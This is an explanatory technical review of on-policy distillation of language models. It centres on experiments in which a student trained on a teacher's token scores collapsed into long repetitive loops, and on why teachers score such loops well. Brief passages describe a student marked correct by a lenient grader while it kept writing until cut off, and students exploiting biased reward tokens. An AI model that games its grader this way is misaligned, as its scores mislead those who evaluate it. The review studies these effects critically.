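The experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which full future credit led to longer and worse answers, come closest to testing the loop example. The researchers suggest a related explanation, that repetitive or circuitous text late in an answer may have a better advantage than the text before it, so adding more of it raises the answer's average score. Their method divides by length, however, which changes the incentive. Suppose an answer has 200 ordinary tokens with an advantage of −0.3 each, and the student appends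 300 loop tokens at −0.001 each. The sum falls from −60.0 to −60.3, but the average rises from −0.30 to −0.12. Both measures can favour a loop that replaces text with a worse advantage, but the average can also favour a loop added after a finished solution.

Piskorz and colleagues point out that when answers vary in length, averaging over tokens no longer gives a fixed multiple of the reverse KL for whole answers. An exact copy of the teacher has zero mismatch under both measures, so the choice of measure matters for students that cannot reach zero.

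For such students, immediate credit has its own weakness. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) ask whether training finds the best available student when none can copy the teacher. They construct a case with two-token answers and only two candidate students. The good candidate is almost as good as the teacher overall. It would do badly after one prefix, but it rarely writes that prefix, whereas the bad candidate writes it often.

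If training begins with the bad candidate, its rollouts keep leading to the one prefix where the good candidate fails. The good candidate looks worse on those rollouts, so training keeps the bad one every round. This happens even if the teacher's probabilities are available for every token. A looping student could persist in the same way, because a candidate that seldom starts loops but handles them poorly would look worse on rollouts full of loops.

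Liu and colleagues correct the comparison by giving less weight to prefixes that the candidate would write less often than the current student does. They also cap the total loss from any one answer. With these changes, they prove that training comes within a bounded factor of the best available student. The bound can grow with answer length, and the proof covers a finite list of candidates rather than a neural network.

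### Several teachers

When several teachers score answers to the same prompt, the student cannot match all of them unless they agree. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, derive the best compromise. Give each teacher a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimise the weighted average of the reverse KLs. Each reverse KL contains the logarithm of that teacher's probability, so the objective depends on the weighted average of these logarithms. The optimum for two teachers is:

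p(y) = q₁(y)^w₁ × q₂(y)^w₂, rescaled to add up to 1

This is a normalised geometric mean. Forward KL leads to the ordinary, arithmetic mean instead. The two can differ sharply when the teachers disagree, as in this invented example with equal weights:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Teacher B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Best student under forward KL | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
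| Best student under reverse KL | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Both teachers take the third option 10% of the time, but the best student under reverse KL takes it about 35% of the time, more often than either of the other two options. Reverse KL heavily penalises the student for choosing either teacher's most likely option, because the other teacher gives that option a very low probability. The third option is the only one that isn't very unlikely under either teacher. The student's average reverse KL cannot fall below 1.24 nats.

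Developers who send each prompt to a single specialist, as the MiMo team does, largely avoid this compromise. In the framework of Di and colleagues, a teacher's weight on a prompt depends on how often its training prompts include that prompt, so if only one teacher scores a prompt, that teacher is the target. The targets still mix when the teachers' subjects overlap, and they can also mix when a small student has to use the same parameters for all of them.

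The geometric mean has an advantage when the other teachers merely lack knowledge. Di and colleagues consider a question with ten possible answers, one of them correct. An expert teacher has 90% of the weight, and the other teachers choose evenly among the ten answers. If the expert gives the correct answer with probability 0.99, the best student under reverse KL gives it 98% of the time, compared with 90% under forward KL. Forward KL does better when the expert's probability is below about 0.76.

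A confidently wrong teacher does more damage. If the second teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and divides the rest evenly among the wrong ones, then with the same weights the best student is correct only 38% of the time under reverse KL, but still 89% under forward KL. A probability this small is extreme for a single token but common for a whole answer, because a total of 46 nats over a few hundred tokens is enough.

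Long answers can even reverse the student's preference for its first token. In another example by Di and colleagues, the expert starts with the correct token, *a*, 99% of the time. If it starts with *a*, it chooses *a* with probability 0.99 at every later step. If it starts with the wrong token, *b*, it chooses evenly between *a* and *b* from then on. The second teacher has 10% of the weight and always chooses evenly.

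For one-token answers, the best student begins with *a* 98% of the time. The formula gives about 85% for answers of 40 tokens and 11% for answers of 100. Taking the geometric mean with a uniform teacher flattens the expert's distribution, so the many equally likely answers that begin with *b* gain weight relative to the few very likely ones that begin with *a*. This gain multiplies with each token. Under immediate credit, the figure would stay at 98% for any length.

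Di and colleagues also treat the student's starting version as an extra teacher when training penalises drift away from it, so even distillation from one teacher has a mixed target. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the penalty's coefficient was 0.001, which gives the starting student very little influence on that target. If the starting student writes a token 5% of the time and the teacher writes it 0.1% of the time, the optimal student would write it about 0.1004% of the time. A penalty that weak can hardly account for a large change in behaviour.

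### Aiming past the teacher

Some developers choose a target other than the teacher. The simplest way is to add a reward for correct answers while still penalising distance from the teacher. Yu and colleagues show that the optimum then has the same exponential form, with the teacher as the reference model. If a teacher is right 40% of the time, then with a reward of 1 for correct answers and β = 0.5, the optimal student would be right 83% of the time. *Beyond the Last Loop* adds that as β shrinks, the target approaches the teacher restricted to its correct answers. The reward raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a habit found in 0.1% of the teacher's correct answers is still found in 0.1% of the student's.

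Reward extrapolation uses no information about correctness. It amplifies whatever distinguishes the teacher from a reference model. Yang and colleagues multiply the log-ratio reward by a number λ, which is 1/β in the earlier notation, and leave the penalty unchanged. The best student is then:

p(y) = q(y) × [q(y) / reference's probability]^(λ − 1), rescaled to add up to 1

The target is the reference model at λ = 0, the teacher at λ = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. When λ is above 1, the student should move past the teacher, continuing in the direction from the reference to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this version ExOPD.

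As an illustration, suppose that a behaviour appears in 0.2% of the reference model's answers and 2% of the teacher's. Suppose also that the teacher's training raised the probability of all answers with the behaviour by the same factor:

| λ | Best student's rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.25 | 3.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 17% |

Doubling the reward would make the behaviour more than eight times as common as in the teacher. The formula printed by Yang and colleagues omits the rescaling and would give 20%. The direction of the change from reference to teacher matters more than how rare the behaviour is. If the reference looped in 5% of its answers and the teacher in 0.1%, λ = 2 would reduce the rate to about 0.002%.

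The experiments tested values of λ up to 1.5. At 1.25, the students improved on ordinary distillation in mathematics and programming:

| Average accuracy (%) | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD (λ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one teacher of equal size | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Programming, one teacher of equal size | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, two merged teachers | 46.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
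| Programming, two merged teachers | 61.2 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics, 30B teacher and 4B student | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
| Mathematics, 30B teacher and 1.7B student | 59.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

The gains over the equal-sized teachers are one or two points. Yang and colleagues checked whether those teachers had stopped training too early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher to 46.9%, still below the 48.0% that ExOPD reached in 50 steps.

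At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may then exploit tokens whose log-ratios are very large because of bias rather than quality. Answers also grew longer as λ rose, and they think a length bias in the reward may be the cause. Both effects fit the formula, which amplifies every difference between teacher and reference, including unwanted ones.

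With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, the target lay beyond the teacher but the 4-billion-parameter student still finished 14 points below it.

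## What happened when students were trained on such scores?

With immediate credit, a student that loops more often than its teacher should loop less as training goes on. Cui and colleagues trained three students this way. Two improved at mathematics. The third began running to the length limit in almost every answer, often repeating the same few words, although its teacher hardly ever did either. Cui and colleagues present this as evidence that a teacher rewards behaviours in the student, "even those it rarely exhibits itself".

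### The teachers and students

| | JustRL pair | DeepScaleR pair | Qwen3-4B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | JustRL-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Qwen3-4B |
| Student | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training problems | Harder part of DeepMath-103K | Harder part of DeepMath-103K | About 30,000 from OpenThoughts3 |
| Length limit (tokens) | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |

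The first two teachers are versions of their student that were trained further with reinforcement learning. That student could already reason at length about mathematics. Qwen3-4B is a larger relative of its student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is a base model, trained to continue text but not yet to behave as an assistant. The prompt format for this pair turned off the long reasoning that Qwen3 models can write before an answer. Cui and colleagues chose the pair because *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* had already reported trouble with it.

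The training recipe was otherwise much the same. Each run had 100 iterations. In every iteration the student wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers per run. The teacher scored only the tokens the student had written.

The software averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. An answer of 8,000 tokens therefore had the same total weight as one of 500, and each token in the short answer counted 16 times as much as one in the long answer.

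### Results after 100 iterations

Cui and colleagues tested the models on the 90 problems of the AIME contests from 2024 to 2026:

| | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Truncated | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JustRL pair** | | | | |
| Teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
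| **Qwen3-4B pair** | | | | |
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The JustRL student ended up close to its teacher in both accuracy and length. The DeepScaleR student improved too. Both students gained by more reliably solving problems they could already solve sometimes.

The other student's answers grew longer than its teacher's, and it became less like its teacher in almost every other respect. The teacher wrote about 3,000 tokens per answer, while the student started at about 1,200 and finished at the length limit. Severe repetition became nine times as common, but most of the truncated answers did not count as severely repetitive. Some of the excess length came from answers that kept restarting their reasoning, a looser kind of repetition than copying the same string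 over and over.

Accuracy still rose, even though only 0.6% of the student's answers ended before the limit. At least 4.8 of the 5.4 percentage points must therefore come from answers that reached it. The grading program looks for the last boxed whole number or, if there is none, for a phrase such as "final answer is", and it doesn't require the text to stop there. A student can therefore be marked correct if it solves a problem, states the result and keeps writing until it is cut off.

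### Which answers scored well before training

The collapse could have been an accident of training unrelated to the scores. To check this, Cui and colleagues computed the average teacher advantage per token for each of a set of answers written by the untrained students. They then sorted the answers by this average into ten equal groups, from A1 (lowest) to A10 (highest). Even in A10, the average is usually a mild penalty rather than a bonus.

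In the JustRL pair, the higher groups contained more correct answers, and their answers were shorter and closer to the teacher's usual length. No group had severe repetition. In the Qwen3-4B pair, answers became longer, more often truncated and more repetitive towards A10. Results were similar when Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, replaced the teacher and the student stayed the same.

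Cui and colleagues also stress that almost none of the answers in A10 were correct in the Qwen3-4B pair. This is weak evidence of a bad ranking, since the untrained student was right only 0.2% of the time, so even a perfect ranking could have made A10 no more than about 2% correct. The trend in repetition is stronger evidence, because the scores placed severely repetitive answers disproportionately at the top. Only about 4% of the student's answers were severely repetitive, so they could have filled at most about 42% of A10.

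In one answer from A10, to a contest problem about the length of a woman's morning walk, the untrained student wrote a few stray characters and numbers, then repeated "T 10" 2,043 times until it reached the 8,192-token limit without proposing a solution. In another answer, the student wrote ".slfwith" on 2,155 lines and stopped by itself after 6,465 tokens, so a severe loop doesn't always reach the length limit.

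The student wrote these answers before any distillation, so it was already producing loops. The teacher's scores could favour loops, even though the teacher rarely writes them, simply by penalising them less than the student's other text. The ranking cannot establish that this caused the collapse, because it describes the scores at the start of training and not their effect on the student during training.

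### What the training curves looked like

A second measurement followed the students through training. Cui and colleagues kept a fixed set of the untrained student's answers and compared the tenth with the highest teacher advantage with the tenth that had the lowest. For each answer they computed the negative log-likelihood, which is its log-probability with the sign changed, so a larger number means a less expected answer. They then recorded how much this number had changed since the start:

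selection gap = average change for the lowest-scoring tenth − average change for the highest-scoring tenth

If training lowered the student's log-probability by 5 nats on the low-scoring answers and by 1 nat on the high-scoring ones, the gap would be 4 nats. A positive gap means that the student has shifted towards the high-scoring answers relative to the low-scoring ones.

The gap grew to 0.07 nats in the JustRL pair (a factor of 1.07 in probability) and to about 26 nats in the Qwen3-4B pair (a factor of about 200 billion). The collapsing student therefore followed the scores much further than the healthy one, which is evidence against random drift. But the gap is a difference between two changes, so it can be positive even when both groups of answers have become less likely, as the example shows. We can't tell from it whether training raised the probability of loops or mostly made the alternatives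 less likely.

The problem was not visible in the ordinary training curves. The loss and the average advantage settled smoothly in both pairs, and Cui and colleagues found no difference in the shape of the curves. This is possible because a student that loops every time can still have a low average mismatch with its teacher.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) call the same thing "spurious agreement" in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The two models still agreed closely on the most likely next tokens while the student's answers became longer and more repetitive and fewer of them finished.

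A measure of variety did separate the two runs of Cui and colleagues. They compared 16 answers to the same problem character by character, found each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour, and averaged the ten smallest distances. The average fell slightly in the JustRL pair and sharply in the Qwen3-4B pair, so the collapsing student was writing nearly the same thing across answers as well as within them.

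They also found that the untrained students gave high probability to what the trained students wrote, and they take this as a sign that training selects from existing behaviour. This is a reasonable inference for the JustRL pair but less convincing for the collapsed student, because thousands of easily predicted loop tokens can hide a beginning that the untrained student would almost never have written. The looping answers found before training are better evidence that the student already looped.

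### Too many differences between the pairs

The healthy run and the one that collapsed differed in more than just the teacher. One student was a reasoning model, and the other was a base model that could hardly answer a contest question. The training problems were different, and one run's length limit was twice the other's. In the JustRL pair, the teacher had also been produced by further training the student. Any of these differences could explain why only one run collapsed, so the comparison can't show that the teacher's scores were responsible.

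*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with two 4-billion-parameter teachers whose test results were broadly similar. One teacher was Qwen3-4B. The other was a base model trained with reinforcement learning, and its most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start. The student learned more from this second teacher, and the gap in accuracy remained even after the two teachers' overlap with the student had become about equal.

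Zhang and colleagues instead held the teacher fixed, using JustRL-1.5B, the teacher from the healthy pair, to train both of the students that Cui and colleagues had used. The DeepSeek student learned well from it. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave much less probability to the tokens the teacher favoured, and at some prefixes it moved further away from the teacher during training. These comparisons measure accuracy and agreement rather than looping, but they suggest that the outcome depends on how well teacher and student fit together, rather than on JustRL-1.5B being a good scorer in general and Qwen3-4B a bad one.

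The training settings also matter. When *Rethinking* distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student was unstable for a while and then gradually recovered. *Rethinking* used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵ and compared the models on the student's 16 most likely tokens rather than only on the one it generated. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped, but a lasting collapse is evidently avoidable for these two models.

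### Leaving out the truncated answers

The best evidence comes from a test in which Cui and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-4B run with the same teacher, student, problems, length limit and optimiser settings. The student still wrote 256 answers in each iteration, and the teacher still scored them. The software then set the loss to zero for every answer that had reached the length limit or failed in some other way, so those answers no longer changed the student's parameters.

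At first the two runs looked alike, because few answers reached the limit. When long answers accumulated, the original run collapsed and never recovered. The masked run also began to deteriorate but recovered.

This shows, as the comparison of pairs cannot, that with everything else equal, the collapse lasts only if the student keeps training on its truncated answers. The student's weakness as a base model, the training problems and the 8,192-token limit can't be the whole explanation, because all three were present in the run that recovered.

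The masking result does not show that the high scores of those answers caused the collapse, because masking removed every gradient from them, including those from the entropy term and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Any training on thousands of tokens of degenerate text might have done the same damage, whatever the scores. A sharper test would keep the truncated answers in training and change only their scores.

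Masking also left the student with little to learn from. In the run with Qwen3-4B, only about 10% of the sampled answers still contributed to the loss, because the rest were truncated or had failed. The masked student's length and repetition rose and then came down again, which slower training would not explain, since it would only delay the rise and any collapse that followed.

The effect on accuracy was modest. The table gives results on the AIME contests and on AMC 2023, an easier American mathematics contest. The last column weights the four contests equally:

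| Teacher and student | Truncated answers | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base student before training | – | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.44% |
| Qwen3-4B, base student | Kept | 29.8% | 3.6% | 10.16% |
| Qwen3-4B, base student | Masked | 34.6% | 6.1% | 13.24% |
| Qwen3-8B, base student | Kept | 28.3% | 4.4% | 10.41% |
| Qwen3-8B, base student | Masked | 32.8% | 3.6% | 10.92% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base student | Kept | 28.6% | 4.4% | 10.49% |
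| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base student | Masked | 33.1% | 6.4% | 13.07% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned student | Kept | 38.9% | 8.9% | 16.38% |

With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the average rose by about three points. Each model wrote four answers per problem, and the number of correct answers rose from 99 to 115 out of 332 on AMC and from 13 to 22 out of 360 on AIME. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the average rose by half a point and the AIME results got slightly worse. Differences this small could easily change if the students answered the problems again. The original run scored 3.6% on AIME here but 5.4% in the earlier comparison with the teacher, which is from the same paper. The recovery in length and repetition is therefore better evidence than the gain in accuracy.

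Even the student that collapsed improved from 2.4% to 29.8% on AMC. While it was losing the ability to stop generating text, it still learned something useful from its teacher, or at least how to present an answer so that the grading program could find it.

### Starting from a better student

In another test, Cui and colleagues kept Qwen3-4B as the teacher but replaced the base student with a fine-tuned version of it. The *Rethinking* team had made this version by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on Qwen3-4B's answers to some 200,000 mathematics problems, after removing incomplete and repetitive answers. The fine-tuned student rarely wrote long loops before distillation, and they stayed rare throughout.

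Its final average of 16.38% is the best in the table, but the fine-tuned student was already stronger when distillation began, so the six-point lead over the base student doesn't measure how much the better start helped distillation. The more interesting result is that there was no collapse, even though the teacher was the same model that had scored loops so favourably. Its scores did no visible harm when the student produced hardly any loops.

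That fits the view that on-policy distillation amplifies what the student already does, but it doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning on 200,000 answers changes much more than how often the student loops. It also brings the student's word choices generally closer to the teacher's, which makes penalties on ordinary text milder and reduces the relative advantage of loops.

### How the models end an answer

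Fine-tuning probably also changed how the student ends its answers. A language model finishes an answer by writing a stop token, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base uses a different one from the finished Qwen3 models. Zhang and colleagues found that this difference was enough to cause a collapse when they trained the same student with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher gave almost no probability to the student's stop token, so training suppressed it. The student didn't learn to use the teacher's stop token instead, because it almost never produced it. The collapse disappeared when they gave both models the same stop token or left stop tokens out of the loss.

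Cui and colleagues' student started from the same base model and had a teacher from the same family, so the same thing may well have happened there, and it could also have affected their ranking. In one batch, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, Zhang and colleagues measured an advantage of about −22 for the base student's stop token, which is enough to lower the average of a 200-token answer by 0.11 nats per token. A truncated answer has no stop token, so it does not receive this penalty, however bad the text is. Some of the apparent preference for long answers might therefore be an artefact of formatting.

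The masking test gives some reason to doubt that stop tokens explain everything. Masking removed only the answers without a stop token, so any penalty on the student's usual way of stopping remained, yet the student recovered. The student may have learned the teacher's stop token from a few remaining answers that happened to end with it. A run with matching stop tokens and no masking would settle the question for this pair.

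### Larger models and other tasks

Cui and colleagues used only students with fewer than 2 billion parameters and only mathematical problems, and they name both as limitations. Similar failures have since been found with larger models or on other kinds of problems, although none came from an exact repeat of the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues saw their base student collapse on programming problems too. Comparing more tokens at each position didn't prevent this. In a version that compared 16, the average answer grew from about 800 to 4,000 tokens, and the share of answers that finished fell from 95% to 5%. At their peak, the loops appeared in 52% of programming answers and 81% of mathematics answers.

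In *SWE-OPD*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix bugs in real software, where the record of one attempt can exceed 128,000 tokens. One student, GLM-4.5-Air, was far larger than any of the models above. It began to repeat itself severely while its training loss fell. This happened when the loss covered the student's most likely tokens, but training stayed stable when the loss covered only the token the student had written. The researchers suspect that the first kind of loss has a flaw that can push probability onto tokens it doesn't cover, even where teacher and student agree. Cui and colleagues used the second kind, so the similar collapse they saw probably had a different cause.

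Large students also failed in *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which distilled a specialist in mathematical proofs into several other models. The answers of Intern-S2-Preview and of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, rapidly grew longer, and many hit the length limit. Repetition rose sharply in Intern-S2-Preview. In one case study, a model reached the correct answer and then wrote the same check of it 972 times. But the teacher can also write more than 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, so some of the added length may be imitation. This makes these runs a poor test of whether scores can promote behaviour the teacher rarely shows.

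## Why would a teacher give high scores to text it would not write?

In tests by Cui and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote no severely repetitive answers, but it scored its student's loops more favourably than most of the student's other text. A model must start a loop to write one, but when a teacher scores a student's answer, the student has already started the loop. The teacher only computes how probable each further token is, given everything before it.

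### A bad start and thousands of easy tokens

One of the untrained student's answers in the top-scoring tenth starts with a few stray fragments, then repeats a Chinese character followed by the word "newVal" 4,091 times, until it reaches the limit of 8,192 tokens.

Suppose the first 20 tokens of such an answer have a teacher advantage of −5 each, a heavy penalty, and the other 8,172 have −0.001 each. The average is about −0.013 per token. A coherent solution with an advantage of −0.3 at every token has an average more than 20 times worse, although none of its tokens is as improbable as the loop's opening tokens.

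This works only if the teacher gives the repeated tokens a probability close to 1.

### Why copying is a good prediction

Some documents really do repeat themselves. Suppose that one document in a million consists of the same line over and over, and that each line there has a 99% chance of being followed by another copy. In all other documents the chance is 1%. An ideal predictor that doesn't know which kind of document it is reading would give these probabilities:

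| Copies so far, after the first line | Probability of another copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 98% |

If this predictor wrote text by sampling from its own probabilities, it would follow a line with four copies of it about once in a million attempts. But if someone else has already written the four copies, it gives a fifth a probability of 98%. Four copies are strong evidence that the document is the repetitive kind, so neither probability is an error.

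Researchers had noticed something similar in language models long before on-policy distillation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable text by keeping several of the best partial continuations at each step. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns, the model soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution instead produced incoherent text. They also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones.

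*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that when a model always wrote its most likely token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also overpredicted repetition when it only had to predict the next word of existing text, which is closer to what a teacher does when it scores. Its prediction was one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was one of them 49% of the time.

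The most direct study of copying is *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The study repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words 100 times each, and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to every token. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. This also happened with random strings, but the probabilities rose faster and reached higher levels for ordinary sentences.

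Sentences almost never repeat back to back in the Wikipedia text the model was trained on (0.02%), so it can't have learned this by imitating loops. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut. After "I love oranges. I love", it finds the earlier "I love" and copies the word that came next. The shortcut is often useful, since names and set phrases recur throughout long documents, but it also applies to whole sentences that no person would repeat. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the share of repetitive words in the training data strongly affects how much a model repeats itself.

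Xu and colleagues reduced this habit by training the model on artificially repeated sentences with a penalty for predicting another copy. A teacher without such training may well keep the habit, but the models in these studies are small and old by 2026 standards, and none had been trained as an assistant.

### A recent teacher inside a student's loop

*Mismatch Matters*, a paper from August 2026, tested Qwen3-8B as a teacher on text from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one rollout, the student kept writing "You are a helpful assistant." on new lines. As the copies accumulated, both models came to give the same next token the highest probability at every position, and the median KL between them fell to 0.0004 nats.

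To test whether repetition itself caused the agreement, the researchers collected natural loops and isolated the string each one repeated. They then built prefixes with different numbers of copies of that string and compared the models on the same following tokens. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and the teacher's entropy fell as well.

The fall in entropy shows that the teacher was becoming more certain of the next copy, so its score for that copy rose towards zero, the highest possible value. A low KL alone would not show this, because the two models could agree while both were unsure, and the sampled tokens would then still have low log-probabilities. The student is equally certain, so the teacher advantage also moves towards zero and the update barely changes the probabilities of the loop's tokens.

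When the teacher took over the writing in the test mentioned earlier, it continued 93% of the student's loops. The test included only answers in which at least 30% of the tokens belonged to a repetitive stretch, and the teacher wrote 256 tokens each time. A loop counted as continued if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences in the teacher's text had already appeared in the last 256 tokens of the student's. Most continuations that met this standard contained no new eight-token sequences.

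The teacher always wrote its most likely token in this test, which makes loops hard to leave. A teacher that samples its tokens could stay stuck at a rate quite different from 93%. If it gave each loop token a probability of 0.999, it would stay in the loop for all 256 tokens 77% of the time. At 0.99, it would do so only 8% of the time. The difference between these probabilities has little effect on scoring, because even a probability of 0.99 gives a token a score of −0.01 nats, far closer to zero than typical scores in ordinary text.

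The same paper followed the student through training on a fixed set of mathematics prompts. The share of rollouts with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. The rise shows that training failed to suppress the loops, but doesn't show that the scores inside them caused the increase. Zhang and colleagues had found that mismatched stop tokens were enough to cause a collapse with this teacher and student.

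### Agreement on mistakes

Repetition is an extreme case of a broader problem. The teacher also did not penalise the wrong answer in the frying-pan example from Thinking Machines, although it contained no repetition.

In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for long stretches of low KL in students of about 0.7 and 1.6 billion parameters, again with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. They examined 100 rollouts from early in training and 100 from near the end. More than 60% had at least one such stretch, and the stretches began sooner in the rollouts from early in training. Two models also agree when the student is reasoning correctly, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the rollouts had gone wrong.

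The teacher's most probable tokens also changed. Before the first low-KL stretch, its top five at each position were often mathematical quantities, parts of equations or words that connect steps of an argument. Within the stretch, they were more often fragments that only completed the local text. Afterwards, they partly returned to the earlier pattern.

Xin and colleagues then compared the updates from different parts of a rollout with the main directions in which the student's parameters had moved over all of training. Updates from tokens before the first low-KL stretch matched those directions best. This is partly expected, since tokens on which the models agree produce small updates and have little effect on the final parameters. It is more informative that updates from tokens after the stretch matched poorly even when the KL had risen again, which suggests that renewed disagreement doesn't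 always bring back useful guidance.

A teacher can also recognise a mistake without this having much effect on the score. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), the teacher's distribution after a failed prefix is a mixture, with some probability on tokens that would begin a correction and some on tokens that continue the mistake. Suppose the student has made an algebra error, and that the two models give the next token these probabilities:

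| Next token | Teacher | Student | Teacher advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" (begins a correction) | 30% | 0.1% | +5.70 |
| Next step of the faulty argument | 70% | 99.9% | −0.36 |

If the teacher were writing, it would have a 30% chance of correcting the error here, and perhaps another chance a few tokens later. But the student writes "Wait" only once in a thousand times, so nearly every rollout receives the mild penalty for carrying on. The reverse KL at this prefix is 0.35 nats, while the forward KL, which weights the correction by the teacher's probability, is 1.46 nats.

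Here the teacher would often leave the bad path if it took over the writing, whereas in the loop experiments its most likely token usually continued the repetition.

### What happens to the scores in long answers

The further a student writes, the more of the prefix is its own text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, from April 2026, tested how well a teacher can continue such a prefix. The researchers sampled student answers to 2,000 mathematics problems, kept those longer than 16,000 tokens, and cut them at different points. They then let the teacher finish each one and compared its accuracy with the student's own continuation. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher after 1,000 student tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000.

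The test used only very long answers, which probably come from hard problems and failed attempts, so the decline may be less steep in typical rollouts. There is also less left to decide late in an answer, and even a perfect scorer might be unable to fix a solution that has already gone wrong. A small gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's scores are equally poor.

Training results are a more direct reason for concern. The same researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher under six length limits. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With 500 or 1,000 tokens, the student received too little feedback to learn efficiently. With 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, and the two models' most likely tokens began to overlap less.

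In the run with a limit of 15,000 tokens, the student's entropy rose between training steps 180 and 250, first at the end of its answers and then at progressively earlier positions. The teacher's entropy on the same text followed a similar pattern. The researchers' explanation is that late prefixes were unfamiliar to the teacher, which made its scores noisy, and that training on those scores destabilised the student. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the student became erratic for some other reason and this made its text harder for the teacher to predict.

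Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found a similar decline with a much larger teacher. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model the unfinished answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter student on AIME problems. As the answers grew longer, the teacher solved fewer problems and gave less probability to its most likely next token. This confidence fell considerably less when the teacher continued its own text, so length alone can't explain the decline. When the teacher took over from the student, its confidence jumped immediately, but by less after about 14,000 student tokens than after about 2,000.

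Liu and colleagues argue that an unsure teacher gives similar log-probabilities to many tokens, so its score no longer distinguishes good choices from bad ones. They conclude that training then reinforces whatever the student already favours. That conclusion conflicts with the algebra of the reverse KL. If the teacher's score is the same for every token, only the student's entropy term is left, and maximising it spreads the student's probability more evenly across tokens. This would fit the rising entropy in the 15,000-token run better than it fits a student that becomes fixed on one phrase.

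Repetitive loops and long, wandering arguments make the teacher's score less useful for opposite reasons. In a loop, the teacher gives the next token a high score because it has become very confident of it. Its confidence falls in a wandering argument, where its scores are low and hard to tell apart. An experiment that averages confidence over many long answers can miss the loops completely.

Teacher scores can still carry useful information about whole answers. *Rethinking* compared the average teacher advantage of correct and incorrect answers from a student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average than a randomly chosen incorrect one 73% of the time. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, the figure was 75%, yet the student learned well from the first teacher and not at all from the second. So a teacher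 that ranks finished answers fairly well isn't guaranteed to be useful for training, and the poor ranking in the Qwen3-4B pair isn't typical of every teacher.

### Two meanings of "rarely"

A teacher may rarely show a behaviour because it seldom starts the behaviour, or because it stops when the behaviour is already under way.

Qwen3-4B rarely repeats itself in its own answers, but Qwen3-8B usually continued a student's loop when it wrote its most likely tokens. Nobody has run both tests on the same teacher, but older studies of copying give good reason to expect both behaviours in many language models.

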